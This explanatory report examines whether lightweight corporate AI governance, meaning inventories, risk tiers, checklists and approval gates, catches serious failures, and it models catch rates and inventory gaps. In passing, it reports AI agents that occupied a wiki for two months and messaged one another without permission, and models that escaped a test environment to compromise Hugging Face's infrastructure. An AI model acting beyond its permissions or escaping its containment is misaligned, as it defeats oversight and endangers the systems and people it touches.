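# Do lightweight AI governance processes in companies catch the failures that matter?

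## What lightweight AI governance consists of

AI governance in a company is the set of rules, roles and procedures that determine which AI systems staff may build, buy and use, and on what conditions. These systems range from a tool that transcribes meetings to a model that helps decide who gets a loan. Many companies govern all of them with three inexpensive controls: a list of the company's AI systems, a form that a team fills in for each one, and a sign-off before release. *Lightweight governance* is oversight that relies on these controls without independent technical testing of each system. Practitioners also use the word "lightweight". *AI Governance Policy*, a template for lawyers and privacy staff hosted by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), uses it in its opening sentence.

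### One system, from proposal to release

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about refunds. Rather than train its own model, the retailer buys access to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It gives the model its refund policy and adds a chat window. The policy allows refunds within 30 days and excludes sale goods. The assistant only explains these rules and cannot make payments. The retailer is invented, but the steps it follows come from real procedures and products.

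The process starts with a proposal, a step usually called intake. Under Open Access Policies' *AI Tool Risk Assessment and Approval Procedure*, a free template, an employee sends a form to an AI governance committee, which assesses the risk and approves or denies the request. Larger firms ask more of the person proposing. IAPP's *AI governance as an enterprise business initiative*, by a compliance lead at the software company Collibra, describes business sponsors who work with the analytics team or the supplier to complete a series of questionnaires before any reviewer sees the case. The questionnaires take up the sponsor's time but, according to the compliance lead, make the review "relatively painless". At the retailer, the sponsor is the head of customer service, who writes down what the assistant is for, who supplies the model, what customer data it sees and whether it can take any action.

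The company records those answers in its *AI inventory*, a list of the AI systems it builds, buys or uses, with an owner and a purpose for each. (Firms that train their own models often keep a technical registry of model versions as well.) An inventory helps prevent a company from having AI systems that nobody knows about or is responsible for. If the supplier later announces a fault in its model, the retailer can look up which of its products use that model and whom to call.

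The next component is the *risk tier*, a category assigned at intake that determines how much review a system gets. Tiers keep scarce reviewers from spending as long on a grammar checker as on a lending model. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, the consultancy BCG recommends that software score a short set of answers and route each request by the size of the possible damage, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether guardrails already exist. In the lowest of BCG's four tiers, self-service, the project goes into the inventory and the team proceeds without waiting for anyone. *AI governance intake process*, a guide from the software vendor Enzai, reserves self-service for tools with no personal data, no consequential decisions and no effect outside the company, such as grammar checkers. The retailer's assistant goes one tier higher, into "light review", because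 customers will read what it writes.

A tier is only as accurate as the answers it is based on. ServiceNow's *Intake requests*, the documentation for a widely sold workflow product, describes a risk class that the software recalculates whenever someone updates the answers on use and purpose. If the retailer later lets the assistant issue refunds, the class can rise, but only after the sponsor amends the form.

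The team then works through a *checklist control*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that it must complete before or after release. For the refund assistant the list might include these:

- Does the chat window tell customers that they are talking to a machine?
- Does the contract stop the supplier from training on customers' messages?
- Can a customer reach a human?
- Has the team checked the assistant's answers against the refund policy?

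The checklist helps teams remember what to do. Most of the ticked boxes are *attestations*, answers based on the team's word rather than on a test result that a reviewer has seen.

The last part is the *approval gate*, where a named person or committee with the authority to refuse must agree before the system goes live. Who decides depends on the tier. In a case study it gave to the IAPP, the payments company Mastercard describes a small core team that screens AI projects across the company and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer. The retailer's assistant needs approval only from a manager in the legal department, who gives it after reading the form and seeing four ticks.

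No one outside the customer-service team has typed a question into the assistant. If it wrongly tells shoppers that they can return sale goods, the legal manager would know only if the team had happened to ask about this and reported the answer. The retailer can't rely on the supplier to catch the error either. The supplier may have tested its model at length, but it is unlikely to have tested it against this shop's rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also notes that most risk management initiatives for general-purpose AI remain voluntary.

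### Where the steps come from

Most of this is based on two documents. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: *govern* (policies and responsibilities), *map* (the system's purpose, setting and possible harms), *measure* (testing and tracking) and *manage* (acting on the results of the other functions). Govern includes the inventory and the idea of matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's tolerance for risk, which is the basis of tiering. Mapping should give a company enough knowledge to make an initial "go/no-go decision". NIST's *Manage*, a page of the companion playbook, describes the approval gate more fully, as a determination of whether the system achieves its purpose and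 whether development or deployment should proceed.

The checklist has less official backing. NIST wrote that the actions in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) "do not constitute a checklist". Vendors have turned them into checklists anyway, as in Airia's blog series *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026).

The light version mostly leaves out NIST's measure function. Under that function, NIST calls for tests before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to actual use. It also calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. A company with an inventory, a form and a sign-off has adopted parts of the govern and map functions, plus the decision from the manage function. It can fairly describe its process as drawn from NIST even if it has skipped the measure function, which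 produces evidence about how the system behaves.

The second document is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A NIST crosswalk, based on the standard's final draft, matches the American framework to the standard's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment (choosing what to do about a risk) and impact assessment. Its closest match for the inventory is a group of items on resources such as data, tooling and computing systems.

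### The heavier version in banks

Banks have followed a stricter pattern for longer. Their supervisors use "model" to mean any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with another bank regulator, set out how to control the damage from models that are wrong or misused. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the guidance, this requires incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who understands a model but cannot delay its release lacks the necessary influence.

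The main means of challenge is *independent validation*, which is testing by qualified people who did not build the system and do not profit from its release. Under the 2011 guidance, validators judge whether the design is sound, monitor whether the model still performs as intended in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If developers do some of the validation, an independent party must review that work critically. Banks should review every model at least once a year and treat purchased models the same way as their own. They also keep an inventory of models in use, under development and recently retired. Heavy governance therefore includes the lightweight version and adds testing.

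At the retailer, people outside customer service would assemble a few hundred refund questions with known answers, put them to the assistant, count the errors and compare the count with a limit set in advance. Any sensible set of questions would include some about sale goods. They would repeat the test on a schedule and whenever the supplier changed the model.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the principle of effective challenge, and validation still generally comes before first use, but much else is looser. How often a model is validated now depends on its purpose, method and rate of change. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers compensating controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The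 regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it, but the regulators may still act against unsafe practices.

They also left out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through other software), because they considered both new and fast-changing. A bank that ran the retailer's assistant would find nothing about it in the new text beyond a general reminder to choose appropriate controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which mentions a plan to ask for public comment on how banks use both kinds of AI.

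In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. It covers what the agency now calls "super intelligence", after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A crude rules-based program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework refers to a complete inventory, approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates" and testing, but creates no enforceable requirements. Even banks therefore have no settled version of heavy governance to copy for language models. The 2011 guidance is still a useful, clear description of what independent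 testing involves.

### Why companies choose the light version

Independent validation needs people who can test a model and are free to do so, and most governance functions have few of them. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and the governance-software vendor Credo AI, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Asked about obstacles to AI governance, 32% named budget constraints and 31% a shortage of qualified AI professionals (the report's own summary puts the shortage at 23.5%). Only 18% were satisfied with their governance budget, and 64% were not. Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. People with that training can review a form or a contract well, but fewer will know how to design a test of a language model.

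The growing number of AI systems also pushes companies toward lighter processes. BCG, which sells advice on such programmes, writes that many companies have gone from a handful of models to hundreds of systems and tools, and that when every use gets identical treatment, low-risk requests take attention away from the dangerous ones. Companies lighten the process partly because some tools, such as a spelling corrector, don't need a validation team, and partly to save time, since a form takes an afternoon and a proper test can take weeks.

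Estimates of how many companies have even lightweight AI governance depend on who is surveyed. In the IAPP survey, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, which can mean very little, but only 39% had a committee that deals with AI. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them and found that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, while 25% had no active policy. Nine in ten respondents said that employees were using AI. Both surveys reached people who work in governance, audit or security, so they probably missed companies with nobody in such a role, and the share of all companies with AI governance is probably lower than these figures suggest.

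### The dispute over light controls

Defenders of light controls argue that, for busy staff, the realistic alternative to a short form is *shadow AI*, meaning tools that staff use without the employer's approval or knowledge. IAPP's 2025 conference session *What is the “Perfect” AI Use Case Intake Process?* warned that a form that asks for too much at the outset gets poor answers and leads teams to avoid the process altogether, though one that asks for too little misses important context. Defenders therefore prefer a ten-minute form that at least puts the refund assistant on the list, with a name beside it, to a strict procedure that protects no customers because the customer-service team avoids it.

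Critics reply that companies may do nothing beyond keeping the list and filling in the form. Airia, which sells AI software, uses "compliance theater" to describe policies that nobody enforces and risk committees that produce minutes but no decisions. In ISACA's poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Tamim Ahmed, writing for ISACA, concluded that a company's resilience may be "weaker than it may appear on paper". The poll results are evidence of poor preparation, but they do not show that companies with policies suffered as much harm as those without.

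Defenders and critics of lightweight governance disagree largely because they measure different things. Defenders count how many systems go through the process, while critics ask what reviewers find in those systems. They can both be right about the refund assistant. The short form got it into the inventory, so the retailer will know who owns it when a customer complains about a refund on a sale-price coat. But the form also gave a legal manager reason to believe that someone had checked the assistant's answers.

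## What it means to catch a failure that matters

Suppose the legal manager who reviews the refund assistant notices that the form doesn't name the supplier, and sends it back. The company might count this as a success for its AI governance. But once the team fills in the name, the assistant goes live and wrongly tells shoppers that they can return sale goods. Whether lightweight governance works depends on which failures one counts and what it means to catch them.

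### Failures that matter

A *failure that matters* is a fault in an AI system, or in the way people use it, that causes at least one of these harms or would do so if nobody stepped in:

- injury to a person
- unlawful treatment, such as rejecting job applicants because of their ethnicity
- a large financial loss, to the company or to anyone else
- loss of sensitive data
- an outage of an important service

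A *paperwork failure* is a gap in the governance records, such as a missing form or a listed owner who has left the company. It can slow the response to a serious failure, but it doesn't harm anyone by itself. A company can also have complete records for an AI assistant that misleads customers.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes some of the same failures. Under *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report any serious incident to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission interprets several of these categories narrowly.

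| Harm | When it is a "serious incident" under the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| Injury | If it is serious, for example if it puts someone in hospital |
| Unlawful treatment | If it significantly interferes with fundamental rights on a large scale |
| Large financial loss | No category of its own; damage to property counts if the property can no longer serve its purpose |
| Loss of sensitive data | No category of its own; a large breach could count as an interference with rights |
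| Outage of an important service | If it affects critical infrastructure and is irreversible |

The gap is widest for outages. If a fault in an AI system shuts down a bank's payments for a day, customers may be unable to pay their rent, but the draft guidance lists temporary downtime among ordinary incidents and malfunctions. Companies also have little experience applying the definition. The reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

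The EU definition is also of limited use for judging a control because it requires harm that has already happened. If a reviewer stops a failure before it causes harm, it doesn't count as a serious incident, so counts of serious incidents can include the failures a company missed but not the ones it caught. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids this problem by using two terms. *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI site, defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to actual harm and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. A failure that matters can be either, provided that the actual or potential harm is severe enough.

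The refund assistant is a borderline case. If it wrongly promises a refund on a €60 coat, one shopper loses only €60, but if 3,000 shoppers rely on the same answer, they lose €180,000 in total. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an unsolved problem. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the EU's draft guidance for concentrating on single occurrences and overlooking harm that accumulates. To judge a control, it makes sense to count faults rather than wrong answers, because one correction would have prevented all 3,000 losses. The refund error is then a single failure, and it matters if the total loss is large. Each company has to decide in advance what "large" means. One reference point is the EU's rules for financial firms,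 under which costs and losses above €100,000 meet one of the tests for a major technology incident, according to *Incident classification*, an unofficial summary.

A case from 2026 is harder to classify. Researchers found that OpenAI's AI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI called this misalignment, meaning that the agents were not doing what their developer intended. Posts on an abandoned wiki injure nobody and interrupt no important service, so judged by its results, the case is not a serious failure. But agents that act without permission for two months could do far more damage if they had access to customer records. The case is probably best classified as a hazard in the OECD's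 sense. A company should log and investigate such an event, but count it as a serious failure only if it can name the serious harm that was likely to follow.

Other definitions would sort these cases differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Under California's law on the most advanced models, an incident mostly counts only if it involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this materially raises such a risk. New York adopted California's definition after dropping an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

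The law can be unclear about whether even a conspicuous failure must be reported. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the same incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Without a common definition of an incident, two companies with identical failures can honestly report different numbers.

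### What counts as a catch

A company *catches* a failure when it finds one that would otherwise have gone ahead and stops or limits it before it does serious harm. If the customer-service team had already found the refund error and scheduled a fix, a reviewer who also notices it has not caught it. A catch can also come after release. If a monitoring report reveals the error on the second day, when 40 shoppers have lost €2,400, and the retailer switches the assistant off, the retailer has caught through monitoring a failure that its approval gate missed.

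Recording a risk prevents harm only if someone acts on the record. The retailer might list inaccurate answers as a risk on its form, rate the risk as medium, name the head of customer service as its owner, and still launch the assistant with the error in it. The entry may help whoever investigates later, but it would not have caught the failure.

Delaying a release contributes to a catch only if someone uses the time to find the error and fix it. If a release waits three weeks for a committee and then goes ahead unchanged, shoppers get the same wrong answers three weeks later. Such a delay is easy to mistake for a catch because it is a visible effect of the approval gate.

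Companies also take credit for repairing harm after outsiders have reported it. Public records contain many such repairs. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract reported responses, including product restrictions, lawsuits, compensation and denials, from 9,705 entries in three incident databases. They caution that a reported response does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. If the retailer fixes its assistant only after a consumer programme exposes the fault, its controls have missed the failure, even though a good repair helps the people affected and can protect others from the same fault.

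### Four links in a chain

For a review to catch a failure, four things have to go right:

- **Coverage.** The system goes through the review process.
- **Version match.** The version in use is still the one that the reviewers saw. If the supplier has since replaced the model, they had no chance to find a fault that came with the new one.
- **Detection.** The review finds the fault.
- **Action.** The finding changes the decision, so that someone fixes, restricts or stops the system.

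The probability of a catch is the product of four probabilities:

P(catch) = P(coverage) × P(version match, given coverage) × P(detection, given coverage and version match) × P(action, given detection)

Each probability after the first applies only to the failures that got through the previous steps. With invented but plausible numbers, the result is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Out of 100 failures that matter, 30 occur in systems that nobody reviewed. Of the other 70, 14 come from changes made after the review. The reviewers detect half of the remaining 56, which is 28, and the company acts on about 22. The company therefore misses about 78 of the 100 failures, even though no single step looks terrible.

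The next table shows what happens to the catch rate if the company improves one link and leaves the others alone.

| Link improved | Starting value | Catch rate if raised by 0.1 | Catch rate if made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.7 | 26% | 32% |
| Version match | 0.8 | 25% | 28% |
| Detection | 0.5 | 27% | 45% |
| Action | 0.8 | 25% | 28% |

In this example, improving detection helps most because it is the weakest link. Raising detection by ten percentage points catches about 4.5 more failures per 100, compared with 3.2 for the same increase in coverage. Detection is therefore the better investment unless that increase costs over 40% more than the increase in coverage.

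The answer would be different for a company that reviews only a fifth of its AI systems, which should probably start by reviewing more of them. But lightweight governance is likely to be weak at detecting faults that appear only when someone uses the system. If reviewers find one in ten of these faults by reading forms, the catch rate in the example falls to about 4%, and reviewing every system would raise it only to 6%.

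The formula is easy to misuse because it measures coverage as a share of failures, while companies count systems. The two shares differ if staff keep their riskiest tools off the list. Suppose the review process covers 70% of the systems, but those systems produce only 40% of the failures. The catch rate is then 13%, not 22%. The formula also describes only a single review. If monitoring after release caught 30% of the failures that the review missed, a catch rate of about 22% would rise to about 46%.

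### Why catches are hard to see

The public record consists mostly of errors that reviewers missed, since those may end up in a newspaper. When a reviewer stops the refund error before release, no shopper complains, no journalist writes about it, and the only trace may be an email asking the team to change a setting. Popchanovska and colleagues similarly point out that engineering fixes, retraining and internal decisions made in response to incidents are usually recorded in documents that companies do not publish.

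Even the failures that governance misses are hard to count. The databases in that study hold 1,200, 1,478 and 7,027 entries, but they define harm and incidents differently, and the same event can appear in more than one. Any comparison of reported incidents between companies with more and less governance has the same problems.

A company's own incident count is also hard to interpret. A company with no recorded incidents may have excellent reviewers, or its customers may not have noticed that the answers were wrong. It may also have been lucky, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a company would average two serious failures a year without any control. If failures occur independently, it still has a 14% chance of a year with none. A control that halves the average raises that chance to 37%. One year without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the control works.

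The company also needs to know how many AI systems it has. If incidents rise from four to six while the number of systems doubles, the rate per system has fallen by a quarter. But the company doesn't know the number because of shadow AI (systems employees use without approval), so it has to estimate it from other records.

Better reporting can also make a company look worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a company makes it easier for people to report problems, its incident count may go up even though its systems are no more dangerous.

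### How a company could measure its catch rate

The cheapest method is a *near-miss log*, a record of failures found before they caused serious harm. Each entry should state the fault, its probable consequences, the control that found it and what changed as a result. Established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

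A log makes catches visible, but it tends to make the review process look more effective than it is because it omits failures nobody noticed. If the log holds six catches and the company knows of four misses, the catch rate appears to be 60%. If another ten failures went unnoticed, the true rate is 30%. The people who write the entries also have a reason to exaggerate the harm they prevented, so someone outside the review team should check a sample of entries.

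*Planted faults* give a better estimate of detection. The company prepares submissions with known faults, mixes them with ordinary ones and sends them all to reviewers who do not know which are which. One submission might include a supplier contract that allows training on customers' messages, and another might attach test results that contradict the form. If the reviewers find 10 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of their sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. If they find 50 of 100, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%. The company should also count how often reviewers object to submissions with nothing wrong in them, since a committee that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

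The result depends on where the company plants the fault. A careful reader can find an error in a contract. But if the company makes a test copy of the refund assistant give wrong answers about sale goods, and leaves the form looking normal, only a reviewer who tries the assistant or asks for test results is likely to notice. Planting faults in both places would show how much the company misses by reviewing documents alone. The exercise can also show whether findings lead to action, if the company records whether each one would have changed the release decision. It doesn't test what happens with systems that never reach the reviewers.

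A company can measure the overall effect of a control through *staggered introduction*. Suppose a retailer has 12 business units and introduces an approval gate in three of them each quarter, chosen at random. In each of the first three quarters, it can compare units that have the gate with units that are still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the gate with everything else that changed, such as a new version of a popular model. Without random selection, the most careful units might volunteer first and make the gate look more effective than it is.

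Serious incidents will usually be too rare for such a comparison. An independent team could instead test a sample of live AI systems in every unit each quarter and count the serious faults. The tests must be the same in all units and cover shadow AI, which a strict gate may increase. Even then, 12 units are few, and lessons from units with the gate may spread to the others, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

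It is unclear whether any company has published results of this kind for its AI reviews. Sidhu and colleagues compared what 11 AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, disclose about monitoring after release. The comparison covers practices such as channels for reporting problems, rewards for finding security flaws, and monitoring of outputs, but it includes no catch rates. It draws on public documents, so a developer may well measure its catch rate without publishing it.

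## AI inventories and what they leave out

A review can catch a failure only in a system that reaches the reviewers, and most companies rely on an inventory to make that happen. The argument for keeping one has three premises:

1. A company cannot review an AI system that it does not know about.
2. A company that keeps a list of its AI systems knows about them.
3. A company reviews the systems that it knows about.

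A company usually can't review AI it doesn't know about, though some protections work without an inventory. If a retailer stops staff from uploading customer records to outside websites, it protects those records even from unregistered chatbots. But nobody can check an AI assistant's refund advice without knowing that the assistant exists. Staff may also know about a product without knowing that it contains AI. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hired a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials did not know that ID.me used AI to do this, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

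Companies may not review all the AI systems they know about, judging by two government examples. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these, according to the court's report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). Some were experiments or simple internal tools that may need little review. At the IRS, the inventory grew from 107 AI uses in December 2024 to 126 in June 2025. Between those dates, the agency suspended its central reviews because federal guidance was changing, and left oversight to the units that used the AI. It resumed central reviews in February 2026, but only for certain aspects of high-impact uses.

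A company with a list of its AI systems knows about them only if the list is reasonably complete. The best evidence on completeness comes from government audits.

### What auditors found in government inventories

Most US federal agencies have to publish an AI inventory every year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Thirteen agencies left out required details, such as a project's stage, the office responsible or a contact, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

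FedScoop reported that the agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs used its own labels for project stages because the options in the official template didn't fit and didn't include "other".

Most of these are paperwork failures. Many entries were poor, but we can't tell from them how many systems had no entry at all. Some gaps do matter in an emergency. For example, an entry without a contact person is little help when a supplier announces a fault. The agencies were also slow to fix the gaps. In updates from 2024, GAO still listed all 15 of its recommendations to correct the inventories as open.

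In the IRS audit, GAO also looked for systems missing from the inventory. It found ID.me's identity checks, which use biometric technology, and several AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. Officials in charge of missing systems knew that the IRS had an AI governance process, but not that it applied to AI supplied by contractors. The investigators also worried about revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. These omissions may matter more than their number suggests, since an error in an identity check or a criminal case can do a person far more harm than an error in a meeting summary.

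The IRS listed other systems late. It had started 43 AI uses before it first published an inventory in August 2022, but it did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. It began work on a tool to identify possible insider threats in November 2022 and listed it 31 months later, in June 2025.

GAO also found at least one fault in 62 of the entries. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS governance team stopped checking entries for quality and accepted some that gave only a name, a business unit and contacts. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. Defenders of short forms make the same argument, which is reasonable as long as someone later fills in the rest.

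The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory until March 2026, although a 2020 executive order required one. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the agency believed from 2021 to 2023 that it had no AI to report, but it was using a machine-learning tool meant to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Nobody had asked about AI outside the chief information officer's department. In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. The staff responsible later left, and the remaining officials could not explain what had happened.

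The percentages from these audits do not apply to companies. Agencies have to follow federal definitions, which have changed from year to year, and list planned uses as well as current ones. Most companies also have no need to publish their lists, since an internal list of 21 systems can be useful even if no outsider sees it. But the gaps probably have the same causes in companies: system owners misread the instructions, nobody is sure whether purchased AI counts, and the person who kept the list leaves. A company with strict central purchasing might do better than the IRS, but most companies have no outside auditor checking their list, so it would be surprising if they typically did much better.

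### What companies know about their own AI

The closest thing to an audit of company inventories comes from ASIC (2024), Australia's securities regulator, which asked 23 financial firms to report their AI uses and received 624. One firm required staff to enter every model in a register and had software to manage it, but while preparing its answer it discovered models missing from the register. Some other firms needed extra time to collate their uses, and ASIC suspected that some had no inventory or had several separate ones. Financial firms have more experience with model registers than most companies do.

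The AI Company Data Initiative collects what large companies disclose about their AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found that only 2.7% of 2,972 companies, or about 80, publicly report having a formal AI model registry.

The 2.7% figure measures disclosure, and a company that doesn't mention a model registry may still have one. The researchers used a language model to read companies' reports, policies and websites and record only explicitly stated practices. The companies could then correct or add to the results. Few companies have a reason to describe an internal register in an annual report, whereas board oversight, which 40% reported, is easier to present to investors. A model registry is also narrower than an AI inventory, so a retailer that buys all its AI may have an excellent inventory but no model registry. The share of companies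 with some kind of inventory is therefore probably well above 2.7%, but these data don't show by how much.

More companies also report that they don't know whether their employees use shadow AI, meaning AI tools the company hasn't approved. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 750 business leaders conducted with Osterman Research, found that the share of organisations that could not tell rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. For AI agents, the 2026 figure was 21.1%. AvePoint paid for the research and sells governance software, so it benefits if companies worry about shadow AI.

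If the two surveys were of similar size, the rise is too large to be chance, though a different mix of respondents could explain part of it. It is also unclear whether visibility got worse, because some companies may have moved into the "cannot tell" group after becoming more realistic about what they can see. The 17.6% includes only organisations that know they can't see their shadow AI. It leaves out companies that wrongly believe their staff use only approved tools, so the true share with poor visibility could be much higher.

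### Where unlisted AI comes from

Most inventory entries start with a proposal or a purchase, so AI that enters a company some other way is the most likely to be missing.

AI commonly enters a company through an update to software it already owns. Suppose the supplier of a retailer's helpdesk software adds a feature that drafts replies to complaints, and switches it on for all customers. Nobody at the retailer has proposed or bought anything, so nobody fills in a form. APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, examined some of the largest and found that suppliers increasingly embed AI in software and platforms, often without making clear which models they use.

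Searching old contracts helps only partly. IRS procurement officials said that contracts often describe the results the agency wants, not the technology the supplier will use. Asking the supplier may not reveal the technology either. One firm in ASIC's review could not identify the technique behind every one of its models, and complained that vendors were reluctant to share more than marketing literature. Thirty per cent of the uses in that review relied on third-party models, and at four firms all of them did.

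Personal accounts are harder to trace. An employee who types a customer's complaint into a free chatbot on a private phone leaves no invoice, contract or record on the company's network. APRA was concerned about staff using AI tools outside approved controls. It found that many firms relied on written policies or on detecting such use afterwards, and had few technical restrictions to prevent it. These restrictions would help on company computers but not on a private phone. An anonymous staff survey might be the only way to learn how common the practice is.

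Staff can also put an approved tool to a new use. The IRS built one AI system to help select tax returns to audit for research. Two other business units now use it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected noncompliance, and all three uses share one inventory entry. IRS officials saw no need for separate entries because the uses have a similar goal. GAO disagreed because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry its own risks. At the retailer, staff might start using the refund assistant to settle disputes about faulty goods. A list that recorded only tools would still be correct, but nobody would have reviewed the new use. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of both tools and uses, which would at least give the new use a place on the list.

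Even a complete inventory soon goes out of date. At 11 US agencies, the number of reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of that growth may reflect better reporting. But if a company's AI use grew at that rate and nobody updated the inventory, one that was complete at the start would cover only about half of the company's systems a year later.

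### Estimating how much is missing

A company can estimate the size of the gap with *capture and recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second sample. If 60% of the fish in that sample have marks, the ecologists probably marked about 60% of the fish in the lake.

For AI systems, the inventory serves as the first catch. The second is an independent scan, for example of network traffic, expense claims and the settings of purchased software. Suppose the company has registered 120 systems, the scan finds 100, and 60 systems appear in both. Then:

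Estimated total = (registered × found by scan) ÷ in both = (120 × 100) ÷ 60 = 200

The inventory therefore covers about 120 of 200 systems, or 60%. The full picture looks like this:

| | Found by scan | Missed by scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not registered | 40 | 40 (estimated) | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The company knows about 160 of these systems from the two sources combined. The other 40 are an estimate that assumes the sources are independent, meaning that the scan is as likely to find an unregistered system as a registered one. The scan found half of the registered systems (60 of 120), so the 40 unregistered systems it found should also be half of the unregistered total, which would be 80. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 180 to 220 systems, which corresponds to the register covering between 55% and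 67% of them.

The larger problem is that the two sources are rarely independent. Software bought through the purchasing department is easy to register and easy to find in financial records, while a chatbot on a private phone is likely to be missing from both. Suppose the company has another 100 tools that neither the inventory nor the scan could detect. The estimate would still be 200 systems and 60% coverage, but the company would really have 300 systems, and its inventory would cover 40% of them. When the same systems tend to appear in both sources, the method underestimates the total and overstates the inventory's coverage.

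The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the scanning software ignores many approved applications and so misses half of the 60 systems that should appear in both sources. The scan now finds 70 systems, 30 of them registered. The estimate rises to 280 systems and estimated coverage falls to 43%, although the true figures are still 200 and 60%. Poor matching has a similar effect. If the inventory lists "helpdesk software" and the scan finds a "reply generator", an analyst may not realise they are the same system. Entries that combine several uses, like the one for the IRS audit tool, make such mistakes more likely.

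The first error is probably more common in most companies because shadow AI is hard to find by any method, so it is safer to treat the 60% as an upper limit. A second method that misses different tools, such as an anonymous staff survey, would show whether the estimate is accurate.

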